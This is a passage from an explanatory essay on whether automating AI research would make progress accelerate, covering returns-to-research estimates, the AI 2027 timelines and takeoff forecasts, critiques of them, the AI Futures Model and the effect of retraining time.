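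Anthropic nevertheless concluded that AI had not doubled its pace of progress. It interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify, and they said the AI available at the time had not helped them significantly. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence but has published few details because the advances are confidential. It also checked early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. The contributions were real but smaller than first thought, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified.

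The system card adds that any acceleration before the release would have come from earlier models, and so would not be evidence of what Mythos Preview can do. Redwood Research objects that if weaker models had already produced a large acceleration, a stronger model should produce a larger one.

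## When can AI research keep accelerating without more compute?

AI research can keep accelerating with the same chips and staff only if each software improvement speeds up research by more than enough to offset the extra difficulty of finding the next one. Forecasters call this sustained acceleration a software intelligence explosion. An AI R&D progress multiplier of 2, or even 10, doesn't guarantee it, because AI could double the pace of research once and progress could then slow down again as the remaining ideas get harder to find.

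### The condition for acceleration

In Ord's version of Jones's equation, AI does all the research, so research labour is computing power, C, multiplied by software efficiency, A:

dA/dt = δ·(C·A)^λ·A^(1−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software efficiency:

growth rate = δ·C^λ·A^(λ−β)

With C fixed, the growth rate rises as software improves only if λ/β, known as r or the return to research, is above 1. More chips make the first doubling of efficiency faster, but they don't affect whether the second doubling is faster than the first.

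Researchers can estimate r without knowing λ and β separately, because when research input grows steadily, software efficiency grows r times as fast. Equivalently, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles.

The table shows what different values of r imply if λ is 0.6. It gives times as multiples of the first doubling.

| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for all doublings |
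| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 111% | 16.7 | no limit |
| 1 | 100% | 10 | no limit |
| 1.2 | 93% | 7.5 | about 15 |
| 2 | 81% | 4.7 | about 5 |

If the first doubling takes six months, the equation reaches its singularity after about 7.5 years with r at 1.2 and after 2.7 years with r at 2. The time also depends on λ. With r at 1.2 and λ at 0.3, it is about 15 years.

The pace of progress changes gradually as r passes 1. Ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times as efficient, take 12.4 times as long as the first doubling if r is 0.9 and 8.5 times as long if r is 1.1. Estimates of r slightly below and slightly above 1 therefore lead to similar forecasts for the next few years, even though only an r above 1 implies an explosion.

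*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) illustrates acceleration with the human population. Successive doublings from 200 million to 6.4 billion took about 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Growth sped up because more people could farm more land and also think of better ways to farm. Davidson et al. expect r to fall below 1 eventually in any field, for instance near a physical limit.

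### Estimates of r

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimated r for several kinds of software. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) reviewed evidence of this kind, comparing how quickly efficiency doubled in different fields with how quickly research input grew. The table adds estimates from *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) and *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). The figures come from summaries by Davidson and colleagues and by Tadepalli, who calculated the chess range from a published standard error.

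| Source | Field | Estimate of r | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | 1.1 | – |
| Erdil and colleagues | Training for image recognition | 1.4 | – |
| Erdil and colleagues | Problem solvers | 3.5 | – |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 |
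| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | – | 1–4 |

Most of these fields are only loosely comparable to research on today's AI, and the estimates vary more than fourfold between fields. The estimate for language models is the most relevant and one of the highest, but the low end of its range is barely above 1.

Measures of efficiency also miss part of the benefit of better software. An algorithm that halves the compute needed to run an AI doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. If it also makes each researcher more capable, research gains more than it would from the doubling alone. Davidson and colleagues therefore count an improvement as one doubling of software if it helps research as much as doubling efficiency would, which raises r. Davidson and Houlden adjusted r upward for greater capability and downward for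 scarce experiment compute to arrive at 1.2.

The downward adjustment could be large. Past software progress came from both more researchers and more chips for experiments, but automation alone increases only the labour. If research output is labour^a × compute^(1−a), the condition for acceleration changes from r > 1 to a·r > 1. With r at 1.2, the labour exponent a must exceed 0.83, and if a is only 0.5, r must exceed 2. Davidson and colleagues give Eth and Davidson's range for r as 0.5 to 2 after allowing for this bottleneck, half the range in the table. They put the chance that software alone can drive accelerating progress at about 50%, assuming that AI has automated the research and nobody tries to slow it down.

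### Adding chips and the economy

Better software could also speed up research on chips, and better chips would run more AI researchers. For chip design, Davidson and colleagues start from an r of about 5, taken from Davidson's 2023 framework. They cut it to 3 because thinking is only about 60% of the input to hardware research, then double it because better chips also allow more capable AI. After an adjustment for ideas getting harder to find, they end up with about 4. They say r for a combination of loops is the sum of the separate values, and give a 75% chance that software and chip design together would accelerate, or 90% if robots also build the chip factories. They call the work a rough research note, and the percentages are judgements.

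Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) develop the mathematics of such combinations in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* In their model, AI is one sector of the economy, and progress in one field of research can raise research productivity in others.

A made-up example shows how two fields can keep accelerating by speeding each other up. Suppose a 1% improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.9% and chip research by 0.3%, while a 1% improvement in chips speeds up chip research by 0.8% and software research by 0.3%. Neither field can keep accelerating alone, since 0.9 and 0.8 are both below 1. Together they can if the product of the links between them is larger than the product of the amounts by which 0.9 and 0.8 fall short of 1. Here the links give 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and the shortfalls give 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so progress accelerates. If each link were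 only 0.1, their product would be 0.01 and progress would slow down.

With more fields, the elasticities form a matrix. Cunningham and colleagues explain that growth explodes if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the loops, is above 1. The economy adds more loops. In one that doesn't need better algorithms, more capable AI raises output, which pays for more training compute, which makes AI more capable.

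One simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues reaches a singularity within six years. Their model includes economic feedback loops, so its scope is broader than whether software can keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their calculation because they expect those loops to work more slowly.

### How much must research gain from each improvement in AI?

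The simplest version of the condition assumes that AI already does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether today's partly automated research meets it. They multiply three quantities, and acceleration requires the product to be above 1:

- the return to research, meaning how fast algorithms improve relative to growth in research effort;
- the rise in research effort when AI becomes 1% more capable;
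- the rise in capability when algorithms become 1% more efficient.

For the first, they use a return of 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. To fit the index into the formula, they define capability as e raised to the power of the index, so one more point makes AI 2.7 times as capable by this definition. The elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency is then about 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

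The remaining quantity must therefore be above 1/(1 × 6.5), or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

They estimate the actual gain per point over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Assuming that AI gave engineers no measurable help at the start and made Anthropic's staff four times as productive by the end, the average gain is ln(4)/16, or about 9% a point. The fourfold figure comes from Anthropic's survey and is generous, because it covers only human work, which is one of several inputs to research. Even so, the product is 0.56. Reaching 1 would have required a nearly twelvefold gain over those 16 points.

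If the gain per point is rising, the recent gain is higher than the average. For example, if the first eight points raised productivity by 20% and the next eight raised it from 1.2 to 4 times its starting level, the recent gain would be 15% a point, almost exactly the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain is probably rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview beat people 64% of the time at choosing what to do next in AI research, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

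Company budgets provide another way to estimate the gain. If companies keep their costs as low as possible, the share of research spending that goes to running AI should reflect how much research output depends on AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that one extra point on the index is worth about 15–30% more AI researchers. At 30%, running AI would have to take about half of all research spending to meet the threshold. At 15%, even spending the whole budget on it would fall slightly short. No company publishes this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low. If the share is below about 29%, even the 9% estimate is too high.

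The 6.5 may also be too high when compute is fixed. Cunningham and colleagues derived it from the effect of training compute, assuming that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much algorithmic progress has mainly helped large training runs. In the extreme case, training runs would be too small to benefit from better algorithms, and capability would stop improving until companies bought more chips. However, researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because training runs were growing. With compute fixed, AI researchers could look for methods that suit small runs.

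Acceleration can also stop because AI improves only part of the process. Suppose training has two necessary steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can make only one of them more efficient. Even if that step no longer needed any compute, the whole process would still need half as much as before, so efficiency can at most double. A test by METR found a similar limit. AI agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements at an estimated cost of about $2,500 for each 1% increase in speed. The agents' result came from a single run, so it is weak evidence about AI research in general.

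### Why AI must become both more capable and cheaper to run

In Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli objects that this would mean enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model divides research into tasks, as Aghion and colleagues divide the economy. It also separates two kinds of progress, capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

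Research cannot keep accelerating without more compute unless AI both learns to do more tasks and becomes cheaper to run. If AI can do half of all research tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61, the value used in GATE, research output can rise at most about sixfold, however cheap AI becomes. If AI instead learns to do more tasks but never becomes cheaper to run, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks. A company with 100 human researchers and enough chips for the equivalent of 900 more can then never achieve more than ten times what the 100 people could do alone.

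Tadepalli therefore calculates two returns, both of which must be above 1. The return to efficiency compares yearly growth in efficiency with yearly growth in research staff:

0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

At these continuous growth rates, efficiency rises about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold. The return is the r from the simplest model, applied to the cost of running AI.

The share of research tasks that AI can do is harder to observe, so he infers it from METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of this growth to software and the rest to compute. He then estimates how research work divides between short and long tasks, which implies that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Software progress alone would then shrink the human share of the work by about 69% a year, while acceleration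 requires only about 28%, which gives a return to capability of 3.45.

That high return depends on an estimate of how common long tasks are, which comes from just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Including tasks longer than one hour lowers the return to about 1.4, which still meets the condition. The return falls below 1 if research tasks are also much harder to substitute for one another than he assumes.

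Across 200,000 random draws of the inputs, the results were:

| | Best estimate | Median draw | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Return to efficiency | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Return to capability | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | – | 49% |

Tadepalli chose the ranges for the draws to cover the published evidence, so he warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, since its return was the lower of the two in 80% of draws. At his best estimates, reducing the return to efficiency by about 6% would prevent an explosion.

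### Why do careful models disagree?

Much of the disagreement is because the models describe different stages of automation. The estimates of r apply once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate whether progress can sustain its own acceleration at the present level of automation. Tadepalli asks where present trends would eventually lead if AI kept taking over tasks without ever doing all of them. Progress could therefore fall short of the threshold today and still pass it later, as AI does more of the research.

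The results are also close enough to the threshold that one reasonable change to the inputs can reverse them. The highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list is that algorithms improve tenfold a year. At that rate, the return to research is about 2.1 instead of 1, and the required gain falls from 15% to about 7% per point, so their estimate of 9% is enough. Tadepalli's result reverses in the other direction if he counts experiment compute as well as staff. Research input then grows at a rate of about 1.15 instead of 0.86, and his return to efficiency falls from 1.07 to 0.8, which is below the threshold.

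These reversals matter more than the differences between the equations, and more theory cannot settle which inputs are right. Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish the training compute of models released since 2024 and to report how their research spending divides between staff, experiments and running AI. They also want a randomised trial that gives researchers AI models of different capability, because existing trials compare people with and without AI, which doesn't show how much difference an extra point on the index makes. Including the economy would require five more elasticities, among them how much a given rise in capability adds to output.

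Tadepalli mainly wants better data on how quickly the most advanced AI is becoming cheaper to run at a given level of performance, and on how research effort affects that pace. In his model, an explosion occurs in none of the draws in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together.

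Companies already have some of the missing data on capability. Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each one, but it has published only the totals. With the individual ratings, Tadepalli could track the automated share of research directly instead of inferring it from time horizons and 15 long tasks.

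## How do the models behind AI 2027 and its successor work?

METR's time horizons are also central to AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds a superhuman coder in March 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year. The scenario came with a timelines model, which estimates when a superhuman coder will arrive, and a takeoff forecast, which estimates how quickly AI would improve from then on. The same group replaced both with a single model in December 2025 and updated it in April and August 2026.

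### Extending the time horizon to a superhuman coder

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) define a superhuman coder as an AI system that would let a company use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. The definition covers building and running experiments but not deciding which ones to run.

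The simpler of AI 2027's two methods for forecasting when a superhuman coder will arrive extends METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete tasks of about 15 minutes with 80% reliability, and the forecast's median estimate was that this horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years on METR's tasks, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years, partly because real projects are harder than the tests. Nikola Jurkovic estimated that a horizon of about six weeks would be enough.

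The forecast depends heavily on whether the doubling time stays constant. Lifland gave a 45% chance and Jurkovic a 40% chance to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Both gave most of the remaining probability to a constant doubling time. The table shows how long each curve takes from March 2025, using their median values and assuming no help from AI.

| Required horizon | Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
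| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six weeks (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| Ten years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

The model then adds about four months for making the coder fast and cheap enough. It subtracts about one month because companies have better AI internally than they have released. Finally, it shortens the wait to account for AI's growing help with research.

Lifland put more weight on the second method, which starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks from METR. Using a fitted curve, the forecasters estimated that AI would match the best humans on these tasks in 2026. They then estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, separate that AI from one that can do the real job. Lifland's medians were 18 months for longer tasks, 3 for larger codebases, 6 for working without ready-made tests of success, 7 for cost and speed, and about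 9 for everything else, or roughly three and a half years in total. The figures from FutureSearch, a group of professional forecasters, add up to just over six years. AI's help shortens these times too, and Lifland expected an AI R&D progress multiplier of 8.5 by the end.

| Median year for a superhuman coder | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time-horizon method | 2027 | 2027 | – |
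| RE-Bench method | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Overall judgement | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

The scenario's date was therefore earlier than anyone's overall median, although both methods had 2027 as one of the likeliest single years.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the timelines model. A main objection was to the accelerating curve. If the first doubling of the time horizon takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take only 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite around the end of 2028, regardless of its starting value or the horizon a superhuman coder needs.

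As a result, the forecast depends only weakly on what AI can do today. If the horizon in March 2025 had been 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, AI on the accelerating curve would reach Lifland's ten-year threshold after 45 months instead of 37. A Reddit user tried this starting value in the full simulation, which also includes the other curves. The median arrival date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in 2026.

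Lifland and Jurkovic argued that, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks takes less extra skill than going from one-day to two-day tasks. If each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the one before, the later step takes 63% as long as the earlier one. They did not base the 10% rate on measurements, and the first version of their model included no uncertainty about it. titotal suspected that longer tasks might be especially hard for language models, because the models have many more worked examples of short tasks to learn from.

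Another objection was that the forecasters had not fitted either curve to METR's past data. They chose a current horizon and doubling time and drew the curves forward. METR's 80% horizon doubled about every 7.5 months between 2019 and 2025, which is nearly ten doublings in six years. Extending a constant doubling time of 4.5 months back to 2019 gives 16 doublings and puts the 2019 horizon about 80 times too low. The accelerating curve gives about nine doublings, so it matches the total growth fairly well. But many other accelerating curves would match it too, including some that never reach infinity.

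Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They withdrew one argument for acceleration, that companies now release models sooner after training them. As titotal pointed out, a shrinking delay makes recent progress look faster than it was. They also agreed that a graph they had used to publicise the work did not show a typical run of the model. But they defended including important effects for which no data exist, and called the model the "least bad" one available. They estimated that the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would still be above 10% without any built-in acceleration.

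Using judgement where data are missing is reasonable, but their reply gives no reason to prefer 10% to nearby values. The curve would reach infinity after 90 months if each doubling took 5% less time than the last, and after 30 months if each took 15% less.

Lifland had already revised the model in May after suggestions from another reader, Peter Johnson. The largest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns to software research, which made the time-horizon method's median 13 months later. Built-in acceleration now began immediately in only a quarter of runs and became more likely as horizons grew, which added another five months. Lifland also gave the 10% rate a range of values, which added one month. Overall, his median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 with the time-horizon method and from December 2028 to March 2030 with the other method.

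In December 2025, the forecasters disclosed a bug that had overstated how much AI would speed up progress before a superhuman coder arrives. In their example, the progress multiplier rises from 1.1 to 8.5, and the code put it at 3.06 halfway through instead of the correct 1.87. They estimate that the bug changed the model's median by about nine months.

### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

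Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, split the rest of takeoff into three gaps between milestones. They estimate how long human researchers would need to cross each gap with no help from AI and no additional training compute, then divide that time by the AI R&D progress multiplier.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
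| Superhuman coder | All coding in AI research, faster and more cheaply than the best engineer | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of 0 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The whole job of the best AI researcher, 30 times as fast | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, with twice the lead over the best researcher that the best has over the median one | 250 | 95 years |
| Superintelligence | Every cognitive task, by a similar standard | 2,000 | – |

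The second gap illustrates the calculation. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that it takes ten years of human research to build an AI as good as the company's median researcher and five more to match the best one, which increases total research 1.5-fold. The next milestone is defined as twice as large a step, so total research must grow 1.5-fold two more times, from 15 years to about 34, which adds 19 years.

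During those 19 years' worth of research, the multiplier rises from 25 to 250. If it stayed at 25, crossing the gap would take nine months. AI 2027 assumes that the multiplier rises by a constant percentage for each unit of progress, which gives an average of about 64. Dividing 19 years by 64 gives 0.3 years, or about three and a half months, the same as the median in its simulation.

The result depends heavily on the five-year guess. If matching the best researcher took ten years instead, the second gap would need 60 years of human-only research and take about 11 months. The forecasters' own 80% range for the human-only time is 2.3 to 380 years. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objects that the estimates for the first gap are based on "educated guesswork".

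The multipliers are no more certain. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster, but that research would still have to wait for experiments and for people to interpret them. They estimated separate gains from concentrating chips on urgent projects, running smaller experiments, wasting less compute and testing more variables at once. Multiplying these gains, with a small deduction because identical copies share blind spots, gives 5.8, which they rounded down to 5.

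The same method gave 417 for a superhuman AI researcher, which they rejected because it felt too high. They preferred two other estimates, both near 25. In one of them, researchers who work 30 times as fast have only a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of their own work, so progress becomes only about 7 times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies that by 3, and making all of them as good as the best multiplies it by another 2.5. Lack of variety among the copies roughly halves the total, which leaves 26. Some of these numbers came from informal polls, one with six respondents and another with eight.

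For the step from 25 to 250, they used the median answer to one of those polls, which was that a company's best researchers have 3.25 times the research taste (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them) of its median researcher. Two such steps give a factor of about 10. This assumes that taste can keep improving at the same rate well beyond the best humans.

That assumption is also their answer to Amdahl's law, which assumes a fixed amount of work. An AI that chose experiments four times as valuable could make progress four times as fast without running experiments any faster. The argument is sound, but it makes the highest multipliers depend on skill at choosing experiments, which people have barely measured even in humans.

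### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaces the fixed multipliers with a speed-up that it calculates continuously from coding labour, research taste and experiment compute. Unlike the takeoff forecast, it also lets the company's supply of chips grow.

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a leading AI project's entire coding staff. This is an easier target than the superhuman coder, which also had to be much faster and more numerous than the staff. The model still extends METR's time-horizon trend, but the horizon now grows with effective compute instead of calendar time. It therefore grows more slowly if growth in the chip supply slows, and faster if AI speeds up research.

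METR (2026) compares how the model combines labour and compute to a Cobb-Douglas formula, the type Redwood Research uses for the progress multiplier. METR uses such a formula to estimate how much researchers gain from faster coding. If coding takes half of their time and AI lets them produce eight times as much code, their output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8, even if nothing else gets faster.

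The default settings still include an accelerating time horizon, so titotal's question about the curve still matters. If the doubling time is constant and Kokotajlo's other inputs are unchanged, his date for the Automated Coder moves five years later, to 2034. With a constant doubling time of about four months, as in recent data, the date is 2030.

In the second stage, AI's research taste improves until it matches that of the best human researcher, which makes human researchers unnecessary. The stage is shorter if AI already has good taste when it automates coding, or if its taste improves quickly as effective compute grows. Lifland and his colleagues estimated the rate of improvement from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other measures. Automated coding also speeds up this stage, but the supply of chips for experiments limits the speedup.

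The third stage begins once AI does all the research. In some simulations it leads to superintelligence within months, while in others progress slows until the company gets more chips. The fastest runs usually involve what the AI Futures Project calls a taste-only singularity, in which better research taste keeps progress accelerating even without more compute or better coding.

Whether this happens depends on which grows faster, the benefit of better taste or the difficulty of finding new ideas. The model measures this by comparing how long successive doublings of the progress multiplier take:

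b = 2^(d − 1)

Here b is the length of each doubling relative to the one before, and d is the rate at which ideas get harder to find divided by the rate at which taste improves. If d is below 1, each doubling is shorter than the last. With Lifland's median inputs, d is 0.315/0.248, or about 1.27, so each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes six months, the fifth takes about a year. With the b of about 0.7 in AI 2027's takeoff forecast, the fifth doubling would take six weeks.

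Improving taste alone is therefore not enough to make each doubling shorter than the last in the median case. It is enough in 38% of simulations, and in 17% the doublings shorten at least as fast as they did in AI 2027. These percentages exclude the effects of extra chips and better coding, which make takeoff in the full model faster than b alone implies. They also exclude any upper limit on intelligence, which would slow takeoff.

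### Why the dates moved later and then earlier

With Lifland's median inputs and an accelerating time horizon, the new model predicts a superhuman coder in December 2031, almost five years later than the January 2027 date from the original time-horizon method. If the original method uses a constant doubling time, its date is September 2028, and the difference is a little over three years. The table breaks down the five-year difference by cause.

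| Change in the model | Approximate delay |
| --- | --- |
| Less help from AI before it automates coding | 2 years |
| New estimates for various inputs, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in the leading project's compute and staff | 1 year |
| Chips for experiments counted as a research input | 1 year |

The largest change corrects two errors in the original version. That version did not account for ideas getting harder to find, so AI that doubled the pace of software research kept it doubled forever. It also overestimated how much AI would help early on, and the bug caused about half of that overestimate. The forecast date therefore moved later mostly because of fixes to the model, and only slightly because progress was slower than the forecasters had expected.

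The AI Futures Project's next revision, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), instead moved the median forecasts for the Automated Coder earlier, Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The forecasters had switched to a newer version of METR's time-horizon data and added three recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6. They had also shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.

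Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon that an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the forecast forward by about six months. The new threshold is a judgement about what the measured trend means, and its effect is easy to confuse with that of the faster trend itself when looking only at the final date.

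In August 2026, the AI Futures Project tried to reduce this dependence on the required horizon by adding two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. One uses AI company revenue, and the other uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies. The forecasters prefer uplift because they are less uncertain about what level of uplift corresponds to an Automated Coder.

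The simple version of the uplift method assumes that the gain from AI, which is uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2, a gain that doubles every five months and a required uplift of 20. The gain must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, uplift would reach 20 in spring 2028. Raising the required uplift to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months.

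The current uplift is less certain. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, since METR's developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Starting from 1.04 adds almost two years to the result of the same calculation. The doubling time is also uncertain. Anthropic's surveys found an uplift of 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 about seven months later, which implies the gain doubled about every two months. But the first figure was a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second was a geometric mean from a different survey. Kokotajlo used a longer doubling time of five months partly because he deferred to Lifland and another researcher.

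The revenue method assumes that an AI company's revenue grows tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, as it has so far. The forecasters then guess how much revenue the leading company would have when it first built an Automated Coder.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made the forecasters somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for all three. They acknowledge they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland saw results from the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift inputs. Overall, the August update moved their dates slightly earlier. Brendan Halstead, whose first forecast was part of this update, lowered the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

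The August version also slows takeoff after that point. In earlier versions, a new algorithm improved AI as soon as researchers found it. The new version adds the time needed to train a model with it, which makes the fastest takeoffs less likely. But after seeing early results from a then-unpublished test of research taste, Lifland raised his estimate of how quickly that taste improves, which makes takeoff faster. All the forecasts now assume that AI companies go as fast as technology allows, so they don't include delays from government action.

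Thomas Kwa's simpler timelines model, which METR published in 2026, comes from outside the group. It predicts that AI will have automated 99% of AI research and development by about 2032. That milestone covers more than coding, so an Automated Coder could still arrive several years earlier. It also falls short of the full automation that starts the AI Futures Model's third stage. Under Amdahl's law, if people still did 1% of the original work at their old speed, research could be at most 100 times as fast, well below the multiplier of 250 that AI 2027 gave its superintelligent researcher.

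## What do the models leave out, and does it change their results?

When the AI Futures Project added training time to its model in August 2026, the fastest takeoffs became less likely. Most other models still leave out training time, and all of them leave out other factors too. The table covers four forecasting models and two of the 2026 papers on AI research. "AI 2027" means the takeoff forecast published with the AI 2027 scenario.

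| Included in the model? | Davidson (2023) | GATE | AI 2027 | AI Futures Model | Cunningham and colleagues | Tadepalli |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growing compute | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | In one version | No |
| Hardware research | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Experiment compute | Yes | Not separately | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Data | No | No | No | No | Yes, without numbers | No |
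| Investment chosen by investors | No, fixed rule | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Time to train new AI | No | No | Not separately | Yes | No | No |
| Several competing developers | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Regulation | No | No | No | No | No | No |

Some of these omissions are deliberate. Davidson's 2023 model included hardware research and rising compute spending, but *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* left both out to model software in more detail. Tadepalli holds the number of chips fixed because he thinks supply responds too slowly to matter in a short explosion.

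### The time around the loop

Ord's example of faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity, with a constant k to set the speed, is:

dA/dt = k·A·log A

Here log A grows exponentially. If A starts at 10 and log A doubles every five years, A is 100 after five years, 10,000 after ten, 10^8 after fifteen and 10^16 after twenty. The growth rate also doubles every five years, but A remains finite at every date. Ord thinks the equation could describe a population of AI researchers who each become slightly more productive as the population grows. But the case is narrow, because replacing log A with its square brings the singularity back, and ideas getting harder to find could easily remove the acceleration.

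Ord's stronger argument is that progress is delayed because an AI has to find an improvement, and the improvement has to reach the next AI, before that AI can find another. He calls this delay the generation time. Suppose it is always six months and each generation adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A becomes 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 after two and a half years. This growth is extremely fast, but A is still finite at any given date, because only a finite number of generations fit before then and each adds a finite amount. If A instead grows continuously at a rate of A² per six months, it reaches infinity after six months, when the stepwise version has only reached 2.

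A singularity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. If the first generation takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, they all fit into five years. Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to keep shrinking like this. Redesigning the software around a model can take seconds, but pretraining a better model takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking technology takes decades. The quickest loops improve only a small part of the system, so he expects their gains to run out if nothing else changes.

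Suppose, in the same example, that each generation takes at least a month and makes AI 1.5 times as capable. Generations reach this minimum length after about 50 months, when A has grown about a thousandfold. Without the minimum, the singularity would come ten months later. Instead, A grows 58-fold in those ten months and continues at the same rate, about 130-fold a year.

A minimum generation time ends the acceleration, but progress can remain very fast until AI approaches some other limit. The minimum changes a forecast for a finite milestone, such as superintelligence, only if generation times stop shrinking before AI reaches that milestone. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, also finds that the length of the development cycle limits how fast improvements can compound once research is highly productive.

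### Training each new AI from scratch

Training the most advanced AI takes about three months, which makes it one of the longer steps in the loop. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much this slows the acceleration once AI does all the research.

In the median case without retraining, software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. But for the whole loop to run twice as fast, training must also take half as long. A company can achieve this by using a sixth doubling to train an equally capable AI with half the compute, instead of a more capable one with the same compute. The pace then doubles after every six efficiency doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. Retraining has the most effect on the fastest takeoffs. In an extreme scenario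 where one doubling would have been enough, the company needs two.

Forethought's spreadsheet model gives much longer delays. The table shows how many months pass between the full automation of AI research and the singularity in the equations.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
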